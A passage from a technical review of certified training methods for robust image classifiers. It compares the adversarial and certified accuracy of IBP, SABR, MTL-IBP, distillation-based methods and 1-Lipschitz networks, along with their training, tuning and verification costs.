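Mao and colleagues point out that certified training beats PGD training under attack at the larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, SABR's lead is 18 images out of 10,000, far too few to be meaningful, and its natural accuracy is 26 points lower. The PGD baseline also seems weak. On the same CNN7 architecture, De Palma and colleagues reached 40.14% accuracy under attack with ten-step PGD training and 37.76% with a single-step method. They note that CTBENCH applied L1 regularisation to its adversarial baselines,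 whereas adversarial training more commonly uses weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports 41.62% for another PGD network. SABR is four points behind the 40.14% network and five and a half behind the 41.62% one.

CTBENCH reports the certified accuracy of the adversarially trained networks as approximately zero because MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images within the time limit. A timeout is not evidence that an image is vulnerable. Ten images are also a small sample. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on ten in a row about one time in eighteen.

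De Palma ran a verifier on similar networks, using the first 500 test images of each dataset. It certified 1.2% of the images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Those 500 Tiny ImageNet images may be easier than average, since a certified network also did better on them than on the full test set. Still, "approximately zero" is a safer description for CIFAR-10 than for Tiny ImageNet.

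The true robust accuracy of the PGD network at 2/255 could be anywhere between almost zero and 72.41%. It is probably much closer to the upper end, because the attack missed at most 11 vulnerable images on the IBP network, where the verifier settled nearly every image. However, Mao and colleagues found that certified training smooths the loss around each image, which makes gradient attacks more reliable, so the same attacks could miss more vulnerable images on an adversarially trained network.

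### Tuning certified training for adversarial accuracy

CTBENCH tuned for certified accuracy, whereas De Palma and colleagues asked how well certified training methods do when adversarial accuracy is the goal from the start. (De Palma also led the group that introduced MTL-IBP, but with different colleagues.) In their main experiments, they tuned the methods on held-out training images, mostly for accuracy under AutoAttack, and used perturbation radii up to 24/255.

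They were especially interested in catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step ones. At 8/255, plain FGSM training collapsed about halfway through. Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or a new regulariser called ForwAbs prevented the collapse at both 8/255 and 24/255. They chose the settings for this experiment using the test images, so it shows that prevention is possible but doesn't give a fair estimate of accuracy.

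The later experiments used N-FGSM, a stronger single-step attack that adds random noise to the image before the step. On CIFAR-10, all three additions again prevented collapse at large radii. They also did so on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, but greatly reduced adversarial accuracy at radii below 24/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM never collapsed by itself, but adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255.

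Network depth helps explain these failures. Before training, the IBP loss at radius 24/255 was about 870,000 on CNN7 and 2 × 10¹⁶ on the 18-layer network. With losses that large, even a tiny α can let the IBP term dominate the MTL-IBP loss. Exp-IBP works with logarithms, so it is much less sensitive to the size of the losses.

The group also trained CNN7 for 160 epochs, a schedule common in certified training. The table gives natural accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs use N-FGSM for their attacks. The number after PGD is the number of attack steps.

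| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 39.37 / 29.43 | 31.65 / 21.72 | 23.51 / 16.73 | 7.29 / 3.78 |
| Exp-IBP | 76.30 / 38.44 | 31.30 / 20.72 | 23.03 / 14.79 | 6.85 / 3.25 |
| ForwAbs | 74.26 / 37.92 | 46.54 / 17.61 | 30.15 / 14.39 | 16.85 / 4.31 |
| PGD-10 | 77.07 / 40.14 | 58.44 / 21.13 | 39.99 / 15.14 | 23.56 / 6.15 |
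| PGD-5 | 79.81 / 37.32 | 64.07 / 18.19 | 49.31 / 11.47 | 28.53 / 5.52 |
| N-FGSM | 77.28 / 37.76 | 62.38 / 7.13 | 57.46 / 0.23 | 29.07 / 0.02 |

Pure IBP, which uses no attacks in training, has the highest adversarial accuracy in the table on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 24/255. At 16/255 its lead over PGD-10 is within the margin of error, but at 24/255 the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Interval bounds also certify nearly all of the images it still classifies correctly under attack, 16.56% of the test set at 24/255.

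The result contradicts the common view that certified training always reduces adversarial accuracy, but it comes from a setting where no method works well. At 24/255, IBP's adversarial accuracy is 1.59 points higher than PGD-10's, but its natural accuracy is 16.48 points lower. A network that always predicts the same class would have 10% adversarial accuracy, not far below PGD-5's. On CIFAR-100, PGD-10 is clearly ahead of every certified method.

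At 8/255, the best α for Exp-IBP was only 0.005. The resulting network has 38.44% adversarial accuracy, compared with at most 36.50% for the published MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP networks, which were tuned for certified accuracy. But interval bounds certify none of its images, though a complete verifier might certify some. Changing the target metric thus made Exp-IBP close to adversarial training.

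A further test separated the effect of the certified loss from that of the attack. It trained CNN7 using only the single-step attack used for most of those published networks. At 8/255, training collapsed and adversarial accuracy was 0%. At 2/255, adversarial accuracy was 74.46%, compared with 69.33% for the best published network. A certified loss can therefore prevent training with a weak attack from collapsing, but it can also reduce adversarial accuracy where the attack works well by itself.

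ForwAbs is a cheaper substitute for the IBP loss. It takes the width of the input range, 2ε per pixel, and multiplies it by the absolute weights of each layer in turn:

L = (adversarial loss) + λ · (sum of the entries of |Wₙ| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| d),

where every entry of d is 2ε. ForwAbs ignores the ReLUs, so it needs one pass through the network instead of IBP's two. Suppose ε is 0.1, the first layer computes x1 − x2 with the range [−0.3, 0.1], and the second layer multiplies the result by 3. IBP applies the ReLU, which leaves [0, 0.1], and gets a final width of 0.3. ForwAbs keeps the full width of 0.4 and gets 1.2. The penalty overestimates the width, but in an experiment on the 18-layer network it lowered the IBP loss about as far as MTL-IBP did.

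On the long schedule, ForwAbs had a clear advantage over PGD-5 only on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. It also needs careful tuning. On a five-layer network, the group first tried only large values of λ, and the best of them gave high certified accuracy but low adversarial accuracy. The group finally used a value a billion times smaller.

### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Two papers from 2026 try to transfer the strengths of adversarially trained networks to certified ones. De Palma introduced CC-DIST, which adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that penalises the squared distance between the student's features and those of its adversarially trained teacher. Features here are the values just before the final layer. The teacher's features come from the clean image, while the student's combine its features on the attacked image with their interval bounds, weighted by the same α as in CC-IBP.

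De Palma applied the same idea to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R, an older method that adds a penalty on loose bounds to adversarial training. The table shows average percentage accuracies without and with the teacher. ImageNet64 contains photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Setting | Base method | Natural | Adversarial (AutoAttack) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 → 81.59 | 69.03 → 70.62 | 63.51 → 64.43 |
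| | SABR | 79.38 → 81.22 | 68.25 → 70.09 | 63.54 → 64.33 |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.87 → 81.69 | 68.71 → 70.51 | 63.21 → 64.09 |
| | IBP-R | 79.55 → 80.96 | 67.53 → 68.98 | 60.84 → 61.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 → 55.18 | 36.06 → 36.40 | 34.89 → 35.05 |
| | SABR | 52.34 → 53.14 | 36.03 → 36.16 | 35.16 → 35.11 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.22 → 54.86 | 36.09 → 36.16 | 35.06 → 34.95 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 → 43.86 | 30.00 → 32.30 | 26.45 → 27.61 |
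| | SABR | 41.13 → 43.92 | 29.77 → 32.32 | 26.46 → 27.31 |
| | MTL-IBP | 41.20 → 43.85 | 29.86 → 32.23 | 26.37 → 27.26 |
| | IBP-R | 41.10 → 44.19 | 29.59 → 32.15 | 25.95 → 27.02 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41 → 28.62 | 16.75 → 18.35 | 13.56 → 14.12 |

The teacher raised natural, adversarial and certified accuracy for every method at the small radii. At 8/255, the only gain larger than the noise was in CC-IBP's natural accuracy. CC-IBP's gap between adversarial and certified accuracy grew in all four settings, for example from 3.55 to 4.69 points on Tiny ImageNet. Judging by the gap alone, one would conclude that the teacher made these networks worse, although none of the three accuracies fell.

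In AD-CERT, the student matches the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Melis and colleagues also tested RSLAD-CERT, a variant that matches the teacher on clean images as well as attacked ones. The next table adds adversarial accuracy to the two comparisons with CC-DIST. In the first, each method uses its own settings and teacher, and in the second, both use AD-CERT's. Each cell gives natural, adversarial and certified accuracy.

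| Setting | Method | Own settings | Shared settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 | 79.21 / 68.38 / 65.20 |
| | RSLAD-CERT | – | 79.87 / 68.27 / 64.36 |
| | CC-DIST | 81.55 / 70.71 / 64.60 | 81.04 / 69.97 / 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 | 53.49 / 36.46 / 35.60 |
| | RSLAD-CERT | – | 53.95 / 36.50 / 35.19 |
| | CC-DIST | 55.13 / 36.80 / 35.52 | 54.32 / 35.69 / 34.55 |
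| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19 | 41.38 / 30.68 / 27.68 |
| | RSLAD-CERT | – | 41.39 / 30.90 / 27.14 |
| | CC-DIST | 43.78 / 32.30 / 27.88 | 43.79 / 32.66 / 23.57 |

When each method uses its own settings, AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy in every comparison, by less than half a point, while CC-DIST has higher natural and adversarial accuracy. CC-DIST leads in adversarial accuracy by 2.32 points at 2/255 and 1.16 points on Tiny ImageNet, but by only 0.11 points at 8/255. Researchers who treated adversarial accuracy as the main metric would probably have called CC-DIST the better method.

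The two metrics disagree more sharply under the shared settings. At 2/255, CC-DIST is 1.59 points ahead of AD-CERT in accuracy under attack but 5.40 points behind in certified accuracy. True robust accuracy lies between 65.20% and 68.38% for AD-CERT and between 59.80% and 69.97% for CC-DIST, so either network could be more robust. At 8/255 the two metrics agree, and CC-DIST is last on both.

The teachers themselves do better still under attack. These are their natural and adversarial accuracies:

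| Setting | Teacher for AD-CERT | Teacher for CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 / 98.97 | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 88.23 / 73.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 / 41.99 | 78.16 / 41.62 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 | 47.18 / 34.17 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | – | 40.30 / 25.34 |

A student had higher adversarial accuracy than its teacher only on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3. There, AD-CERT reached 98.85% natural, 94.64% adversarial and 93.98% certified accuracy. At 0.1, the corresponding figures were 99.25%, 98.55% and 98.53%. The largest loss of natural accuracy was at 8/255, where both students scored about 20 points or more below their teachers.

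To see what the teacher contributes, Melis and colleagues removed the IBP terms and trained students on CIFAR-10 by distillation alone. Each cell again gives natural accuracy, then adversarial accuracy.

| What the student matches | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| (teacher itself) | 88.67 / 72.41 | 78.95 / 42.48 |
| Probabilities, clean images only | 89.89 / 30.72 | 81.32 / 0.52 |
| Probabilities, attacked images (as in AD-CERT) | 88.64 / 73.62 | 77.08 / 41.64 |
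| Probabilities, both (as in RSLAD-CERT) | 87.88 / 73.32 | 76.47 / 42.38 |
| Features, attacked images (as in CC-DIST) | 89.52 / 73.55 | 78.95 / 37.49 |

The student that copied its teacher only on clean images has the highest natural accuracy at both radii, but it withstands almost no attacks at 8/255. Matching features preserved the teacher's adversarial accuracy at 2/255 but lost five points of it at 8/255. That was also the only setting in which CC-DIST had lower adversarial accuracy than AD-CERT when the two shared a teacher.

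## Training cost

Most of the newer certified training methods attack the images in every batch during training, which takes time that plain IBP does not need. CC-DIST and AD-CERT also need a trained teacher. A method's total training time is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps and by the number of configurations that researchers train before choosing one. Studies differ in which of these three factors they hold equal across methods, and this can change which method looks best.

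### The cost of one training step

Mao and colleagues measure the time per training step in units of T, the time ordinary training takes for one forward and one backward pass on a batch. IBP takes 2T because it carries a lower and an upper bound through the network. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion takes 4T because it also works backwards through the network to tighten the bound on the output. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass to find the gradient, so M attack steps add M × T. PGD training therefore takes (M + 1)T, while SABR and MTL-IBP take (M + 2)T.

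M counts attack steps across all restarts. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBENCH runs eight attack steps from each of three random starting points, so M = 24 and a SABR step requires 26T, thirteen times as much as an IBP step.

TAPS has a longer formula because it splits the network in two:

2t + K · (M + 1) · (T − t),

where t is the part of T that the early layers take and K is the number of classes. The early layers cost 2t for interval propagation. The later layers cost much more, because TAPS attacks them separately for each class. CTBENCH's TAPS network for this setting leaves five of CNN7's six ReLU layers to the attack. If those later layers take 90% of T, to assume a figure, a step costs 0.2T + 10 × 25 × 0.9T, or about 225T. STAPS needs a further (M + 1)T to place its small box, but it leaves only one ReLU layer to the class-by-class attack. The next table assumes that this last part takes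 10% of T.

| Method | Cost of a step, M = 24 | Predicted, relative to IBP | Measured training time (seconds) | Measured, relative to IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2T | 1 | 12,000 | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 4T | 2 | 27,000 | 2.3 |
| PGD | 25T | 12.5 | 28,000 | 2.3 |
| SABR | 26T | 13 | 24,000 | 2.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 26T | 13 | 36,000 | 3.0 |
| STAPS | about 52T | 26 | 45,000 | 3.8 |
| TAPS | about 225T | 113 | 110,000 | 9.2 |

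### Where the formulas and the clock disagree

The formula for CROWN-IBP, which uses no attacks, comes close to the measured time. The formulas greatly overestimate the time for every method that uses attacks. SABR's formula predicts that it takes thirteen times as long as IBP, but it took only twice as long. It also finished before PGD training, which has a lower predicted time.

An attack step probably takes less time than T. An ordinary training step computes gradients for the weights as well as for the values passing through the network, and an attack needs only the second kind, so an attack step may take about two thirds of T. SABR would then take 18T, still nine times as long as IBP. The three starts can also run in parallel as one larger batch, which takes less than three times as long as a single start if the GPU has spare capacity. With only one start, M would be 8 and the formula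 would give 10T, five times as long as IBP. IBP's time also includes work that its formula leaves out, such as an extra regulariser early in training. All of these would narrow the gap, but it is not clear that they explain all of it.

The formulas are also identical for some methods with different measured training times. MTL-IBP and SABR share a formula, but MTL-IBP took 1.5 times as long. Strictly, MTL-IBP's formula should be (M + 3)T, because the method computes an adversarial loss and a verified loss after the attack, but with M = 24 that adds only 4%. PGD and EDAC also share a formula, yet EDAC took 130,000 seconds, more than four times as long as PGD.

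The formulas are still useful for seeing which settings drive the cost. At 8/255, MTL-IBP attacks with one step per start while SABR uses ten, and MTL-IBP trained in about half the time, 22,000 seconds against 41,000. TAPS leaves only one ReLU layer to the attack at that radius, and its time fell to 33,000 seconds even though training ran for half as many epochs again. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.)

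Of the six certified training methods, only IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are on the Pareto front for training time, natural accuracy and certified accuracy at 2/255. IBP is on it because it is the fastest. SABR is faster than CROWN-IBP and TAPS and has higher natural and certified accuracy than either, and MTL-IBP beats STAPS on all three metrics. At 8/255, MTL-IBP takes twice as long to train as IBP, and its gain of 5.77 points in natural accuracy justifies the extra time better than its gain of 0.13 points in certified accuracy.

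Hardware differences make training times hard to compare across papers, and sometimes within one. Mao and colleagues trained their networks for radius 2/255 on an NVIDIA L4 and those for 8/255 on an RTX 2080 Ti. An epoch of IBP training took about 75 seconds on the L4 and 46 on the 2080 Ti, although the architecture, dataset and method were the same. The total times, 12,000 seconds at 2/255 and 11,000 at 8/255, could therefore suggest that IBP needs about the same amount of computation at both radii, even though it ran for 160 epochs at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255.

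Dividing by a baseline from the same study helps, but not completely. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) timed CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with an RTX 2080 Ti. An epoch took 30.0 seconds for ordinary training, 54.8 for IBP and 78.5 for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. IBP took 1.8T, close to the value from the formula, but CROWN-IBP took 2.6T instead of 4T.

### Shorter training as the advance

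Shi and colleagues' main result was faster training. Each step of IBP and CROWN-IBP took little compute, but researchers trained them for 2,000 epochs or more on CIFAR-10 and spent much of that time slowly raising the perturbation radius from zero. Shi and colleagues found that the initial weights were part of the reason training needed such a slow start.

At the start of training, the average width of the interval bounds changes from one layer to the next by a factor of

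(n / 2) · (average absolute weight),

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. With a standard initialisation this factor is √n / 4. For a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs it is about 45, so a single layer makes the bounds 45 times wider. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π) / n, which makes the factor exactly 1. They also add batch normalisation after every layer and two regularisers, one against widening bounds and one against neurons that never switch on.

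The table shows their results for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, next to the earlier results they list. Certified accuracy comes from interval bounds, and GPU-hours are hours multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Method | Epochs | GPU-hours | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, original version | 3,200 | 45 | 31.56 |
| CROWN-IBP, original version | 3,200 | 101 | 33.06 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 58 | 33.38 |
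| IBP with full batch normalisation | 160 | 2.4 | 32.99 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion and full batch normalisation | 160 | 3.0 | 30.33 |
| Shi and colleagues | 160 | 2.6 | 34.42 |

The last three rows are averages over five runs. The best run of Shi and colleagues reached 34.97%, the figure used for IBP in later comparisons, including CTBENCH's. Their method cut training cost by a factor of about 22 compared with the 2,000-epoch recipe and still gained certified accuracy. The earlier networks lacked some of the batch normalisation, but this slight difference could hardly account for a saving this large.

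Batch normalisation contributed more to the gain than the new initialisation and regularisers. Without any of these changes, IBP reached 30.57% in 160 epochs. Full batch normalisation raised this by 2.42 points, and the other changes added 1.43 points.

The ranking of the older methods also depended on training length. CROWN-IBP beat IBP in the long runs but lost to it by 2.66 points at 160 epochs. Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in a network built from a different kind of neuron. Its published certified accuracy was 35.10% after 800 epochs, but it fell to 31.56% when they shortened training to 160. Comparing methods at equal epochs therefore favours those that learn quickly, while comparing published results favours researchers with enough compute for the longest runs.

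Later methods adopted the short schedule but used part of the time it saved to run attacks during training. CTBENCH's TAPS network at 2/255 took about 31 hours to train on one GPU, again close to the 45 GPU-hours of the original IBP recipe, though on a different GPU.

### Networks that certify themselves

1-Lipschitz networks move most of the computation for certification into training. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input, measured in L2 (straight-line) distance. If every layer has this property, so does the whole network. A perturbation of length ε then moves the vector of logits by at most ε, and changes the gap between any two logits by at most √2 · ε. The prediction cannot change if the winning logit leads by more than that. For example, if the lead is 0.5, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 / √2, or about 0.35, can change the prediction. Certification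 therefore takes one forward pass, with no separate verifier or timeout.

These certificates are not comparable with the L∞ results for CNN7. The usual L2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, and a change of 2/255 to each of an image's 3,072 values has an L2 norm of about 111/255.

It is difficult to keep every layer 1-Lipschitz while training changes its weights. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau et al., 2024) tests seven methods. AOL rescales the weights so that the layer cannot stretch its input. BCOP, Cayley and LOT turn the weights into an orthogonal transformation, which preserves lengths. SOC also preserves lengths, using a series of five convolutions during training and twelve afterwards. CPL subtracts a correction from its input and computes that correction with two convolutions that share the same weights. SLL combines CPL's design with AOL's rescaling.

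Every method had the same training time on one A100 GPU, instead of the same number of epochs. The budgets were 2, 10 and 24 hours, and the networks came in four sizes from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. For each combination of method, size and dataset, the learning rate and weight decay were chosen from 16 random trials on held-out training images. The table gives the best certified accuracy across the four network sizes after 24 hours, at radius 36/255. Imagenette is a ten-class dataset with larger photographs.

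| Layer | Training time per epoch, compared with a standard convolution | CIFAR-10 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) | Imagenette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | slightly longer | 65.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| SOC | about 3 times as long | 66.3 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| AOL | similar for small networks, longer for large ones | 61.5 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| SLL | similar for small networks, longer for large ones | 62.8 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
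| BCOP | much longer | 61.5 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | much longer | 61.1 | 19.5 | 75.8 |
| LOT | much longer | 64.6 | 21.9 | – |

The number of operations also did not predict training time well. The number of operations in a convolution grows with the square of the network's width, but training time for standard convolutions grew at most in proportion to the width. Prach and colleagues conclude that parallel processing on the GPU and the overhead of other operations strongly affect training time. For the same reason, CPL is only slightly slower than a standard network, even though it uses twice as many convolutions.

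Memory requirements can rule out a method. Training stores the intermediate results of the weight transformations, and for BCOP, Cayley and LOT this storage grows with the square of the width. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of memory. After training, the transformed weights can be stored and reused, so AOL and BCOP run as fast as a standard convolution. SOC remains slow because it applies its series of convolutions to every image.

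Prach and colleagues scored each method from 1 to 5 on six metrics: natural accuracy, certified accuracy, and time and memory for both training and inference. They recommend CPL overall, but suggest SOC when computing resources are plentiful and speed is not critical, and AOL or BCOP when inference has to be fast. Certified accuracy alone would have led to a different recommendation, since SOC beats CPL on three of the four datasets and CPL comes first only on Imagenette. On CIFAR-100, for example, SOC reaches 34.9% and CPL 33.2%.

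The recommendation also depends on the time limit. A larger network completes fewer epochs in 24 hours, and the second-largest size usually did better than the largest. For LOT on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 64.6% at the second-smallest size to 58.7% at the next size up. With more training time, the larger LOT network might well outperform the smaller one. Still, SOC and LOT were among the most accurate methods despite being slow to train.

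The extra computation may add little accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, cite the comparison as a sign that methods with very different time and memory demands reach quite similar certified accuracy. They argue that the amount of training data is the main limit. They usually train their own final networks for 3,000 epochs, about as long as the schedules that Shi and colleagues aimed to replace.

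*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, describes certification by a single forward pass as requiring the least computation currently known for such a guarantee, but this excludes training. Brau and colleagues explain that an ordinary network also has some Lipschitz constant L, the most by which it can stretch a distance, and that the certified radius shrinks in proportion to 1/L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound on L that is easy to compute but usually so large that the certificates are tiny. Useful certificates therefore require training that controls L and widens the gaps between logits, and the measurements of Prach and colleagues show how much the resources needed to control L can vary.

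### The cost of tuning

The time for one training run doesn't include the earlier runs used to search for its settings. Kaulen and colleagues report how long this search took for each method on H100 GPUs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 (hours) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (hours) | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96 | 159 | 758 |
| SABR | 227 | 297 | 1,495 |
| MTL-IBP | 237 | 340 | 1,577 |
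| CROWN-IBP | 318 | 457 | 1,568 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the four searches take almost 5,400 hours in total, or about 225 days on a single GPU. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring this much computation for fair evaluation may restrict the field to groups with large computing clusters.

At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP took about 2.4 and 2.5 times as long as IBP. These ratios fit the step formulas much better than CTBENCH's timings do. The search allowed one start and one to ten attack steps, for which the formula gives 3T to 12T, or 1.5 to 6 times as long as IBP. CROWN-IBP was the slowest method on CIFAR-10 because it ran there without loss fusion. The search behind its improved results on the fronts therefore took 3.3 times as long as IBP's, whereas in CTBENCH one CROWN-IBP run took 2.3 times as long as one IBP run.

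There is a good case for counting tuning time in a method's evaluation, because someone who wants to train on a new dataset has no published configuration to copy and has to search for one. The same number of trials can also take much longer with one method than with another. In the hours that CROWN-IBP needed for its 300 trials at 2/255, IBP could have run almost 1,000.

For 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues list the area under each front after different numbers of trials, so the effect of giving every method the same number of hours can be estimated. If every method had stopped after the 159 hours that IBP needed, CROWN-IBP would have completed about 35 trials per run, MTL-IBP 47 and SABR 53. IBP's lead over the runner-up would have been at least 0.014 instead of 0.006, on areas of about 0.2. CROWN-IBP might also have lost second place to MTL-IBP. The estimate assumes that all trials of a method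 take about the same time, and it uses areas based on incomplete verification.

The hours should still not be combined with accuracy into a single score. They depend on the GPU, the batch size and the width of the search space, none of which is part of the method, and they matter little to someone who downloads a trained network or reuses a published configuration. A combined score would also have to weight GPU-hours against accuracy, and a university group and a large company would choose very different weights. It is more useful to report the number of trials, the GPU-hours and the hardware next to the accuracies, along with the front after a quarter or half of the budget, so that readers can see what a method achieves with the resources they have.

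## Certification time

Certified accuracy rises with the amount of computation used for proofs, and it rises much faster for some networks than for others. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the methods with the lowest certified accuracy under a verifier that uses little computation have the highest under one that uses much more. Proof times can also differ more than tenfold between networks with nearly the same certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that much shorter timeouts produce almost the same Pareto fronts, and they argue that researchers should aim for networks that take little computation to verify.

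### The same networks under three verifiers

Mao and colleagues certified their six CTBENCH networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with interval bounds alone, with CROWN-IBP bounds, and with the complete verifier MN-BaB, limited to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column gives the time to certify all 10,000 test images with all three verifiers in sequence.

| Training method | IBP verifier (%) | CROWN-IBP verifier (%) | MN-BaB (%) | Added by MN-BaB (points) | Time (hours) |
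|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 1.42 | 36 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 2.25 | 53 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 18.82 | 44 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 11.13 | 31 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 33.29 | 83 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 41.10 | 75 |

The methods' ranking under MN-BaB is the reverse of their ranking under interval bounds. A paper that allowed only a few milliseconds per image would therefore rank them in almost the opposite order from one that allowed 15 minutes.

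MN-BaB runs only on images that the cheap verifiers could not certify, so it probably takes up most of the certification time. On the IBP network, it certified 142 more images in about 36 hours, one every 15 minutes. On the MTL-IBP network, it certified 4,110 more in 75 hours, about one a minute. Skipping complete verification would save about a day and a half on the IBP network and lower certified accuracy by 1.42 points. On the MTL-IBP network, it would lower certified accuracy by 41.10 points.

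Running faster verifiers first can save a lot of time. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) tested this on images of handwritten digits. A verifier based on semidefinite programming, which gives tight bounds but needs a lot of computation, took 156 minutes by itself and certified 22% of the images. Running a faster verifier based on linear programming first cut the total time to 72 minutes and raised certified accuracy to 36%. Accuracy rose because an image needs a valid proof from only one verifier, and the slower one often failed to converge, even on images that the faster one could certify.

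Networks with nearly equal certified accuracy can take very different amounts of time to certify. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CTBENCH's IBP network has 35.28% certified accuracy and its SABR network has 35.34%, but certification took about 5 hours for IBP and 18 for SABR. The SABR network's clean accuracy is also 4.20 percentage points higher, which may justify the extra time, but certified accuracy doesn't reflect either difference.

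Some of CTBENCH's certification times are hard to reconcile with its timeout. At 2/255, MN-BaB left 328 images undecided on the MTL-IBP network. If each had used its full 1,000 seconds, they alone would have taken 91 hours, but the listed total is 75. The mismatch is much larger on Tiny ImageNet, with 76 undecided images for MTL-IBP and a total of only 1.4 hours. The verifier may have stopped early on some images, perhaps because it ran out of memory, or the listed times may leave something out. The listed times are therefore better read as rough magnitudes.

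### Seconds per image

Kaulen and colleagues report the average time per image for the networks on their Pareto fronts. They used the verifier αβ-CROWN on H100 GPUs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and 300 seconds on MNIST.

| Setting | IBP (s) | CROWN-IBP (s) | SABR (s) | MTL-IBP (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.39 | 27.11 | 52.03 | 47.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 13.69 | 9.10 | 15.54 | 11.73 |
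| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 16.32 | 15.12 | 45.68 | 37.43 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 3.16 | 27.05 | 4.79 | 55.02 |

At 2/255, an average MTL-IBP network takes 47.35 seconds per image to certify, or about 132 hours for the 10,000 test images. An average IBP network takes about 21 hours. The MTL-IBP search trained 300 networks in 237 hours, or about 47 minutes each, including the incomplete verification that guided the search. Certifying one of those networks with αβ-CROWN took more than 160 times as long as training it.

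The MNIST row has the clearest case of similar certified accuracy with different certification times. The listed IBP configurations reach up to 94.00% certified accuracy and the listed MTL-IBP configuration reaches 93.73%, but an average image took 17 times as long on the MTL-IBP front. Timeouts cannot explain this difference. The MTL-IBP configuration has 98.66% natural accuracy, so fewer than 5% of the images are correctly classified but not certified, and at 300 seconds each they would add at most 15 seconds to the average. If this configuration is typical of its front, the other 40 seconds come mostly from slow successful proofs.

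These times depend on more than the training method. At 2/255, an MTL-IBP network took about twice as long to certify as an IBP network in CTBENCH, but more than six times as long on the fronts. At 8/255, certification was about three times faster for IBP than for MTL-IBP in CTBENCH, but slightly slower on the fronts. The two studies used different verifiers, GPUs and networks. CTBENCH's IBP network finished training on the verified loss alone, while the clean loss still had roughly half the weight or more for the listed IBP networks on the 8/255 front. Keeping the clean loss raises natural accuracy but probably loosens the bounds, which leaves more work for the verifier.

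Certification time also depends on the verifier's settings. Kaulen and colleagues note that αβ-CROWN needs careful tuning for its best results, but they ran it in its standard configuration because tuned settings might have suited one training method or architecture better than another. This makes the comparison more even, but the measured times are longer than an expert might need.

### Cutting the timeout

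To find out how much of this time was necessary, Kaulen and colleagues compared the fronts they would have obtained with shorter timeouts. A limit of 100 seconds was enough to recover most of the configurations on the 1,000-second fronts for CIFAR-10, while Tiny ImageNet required 250 seconds. The table shows the total time for certifying each front.

| Setting | Method | 1,000 s limit (hours) | Shorter limit (hours) | Saving |
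|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 1,311 | 208 (100 s) | 6.3-fold |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 1,585 | 227 (100 s) | 7.0-fold |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 208 | 119 (250 s) | 1.7-fold |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 888 | 445 (250 s) | 2.0-fold |

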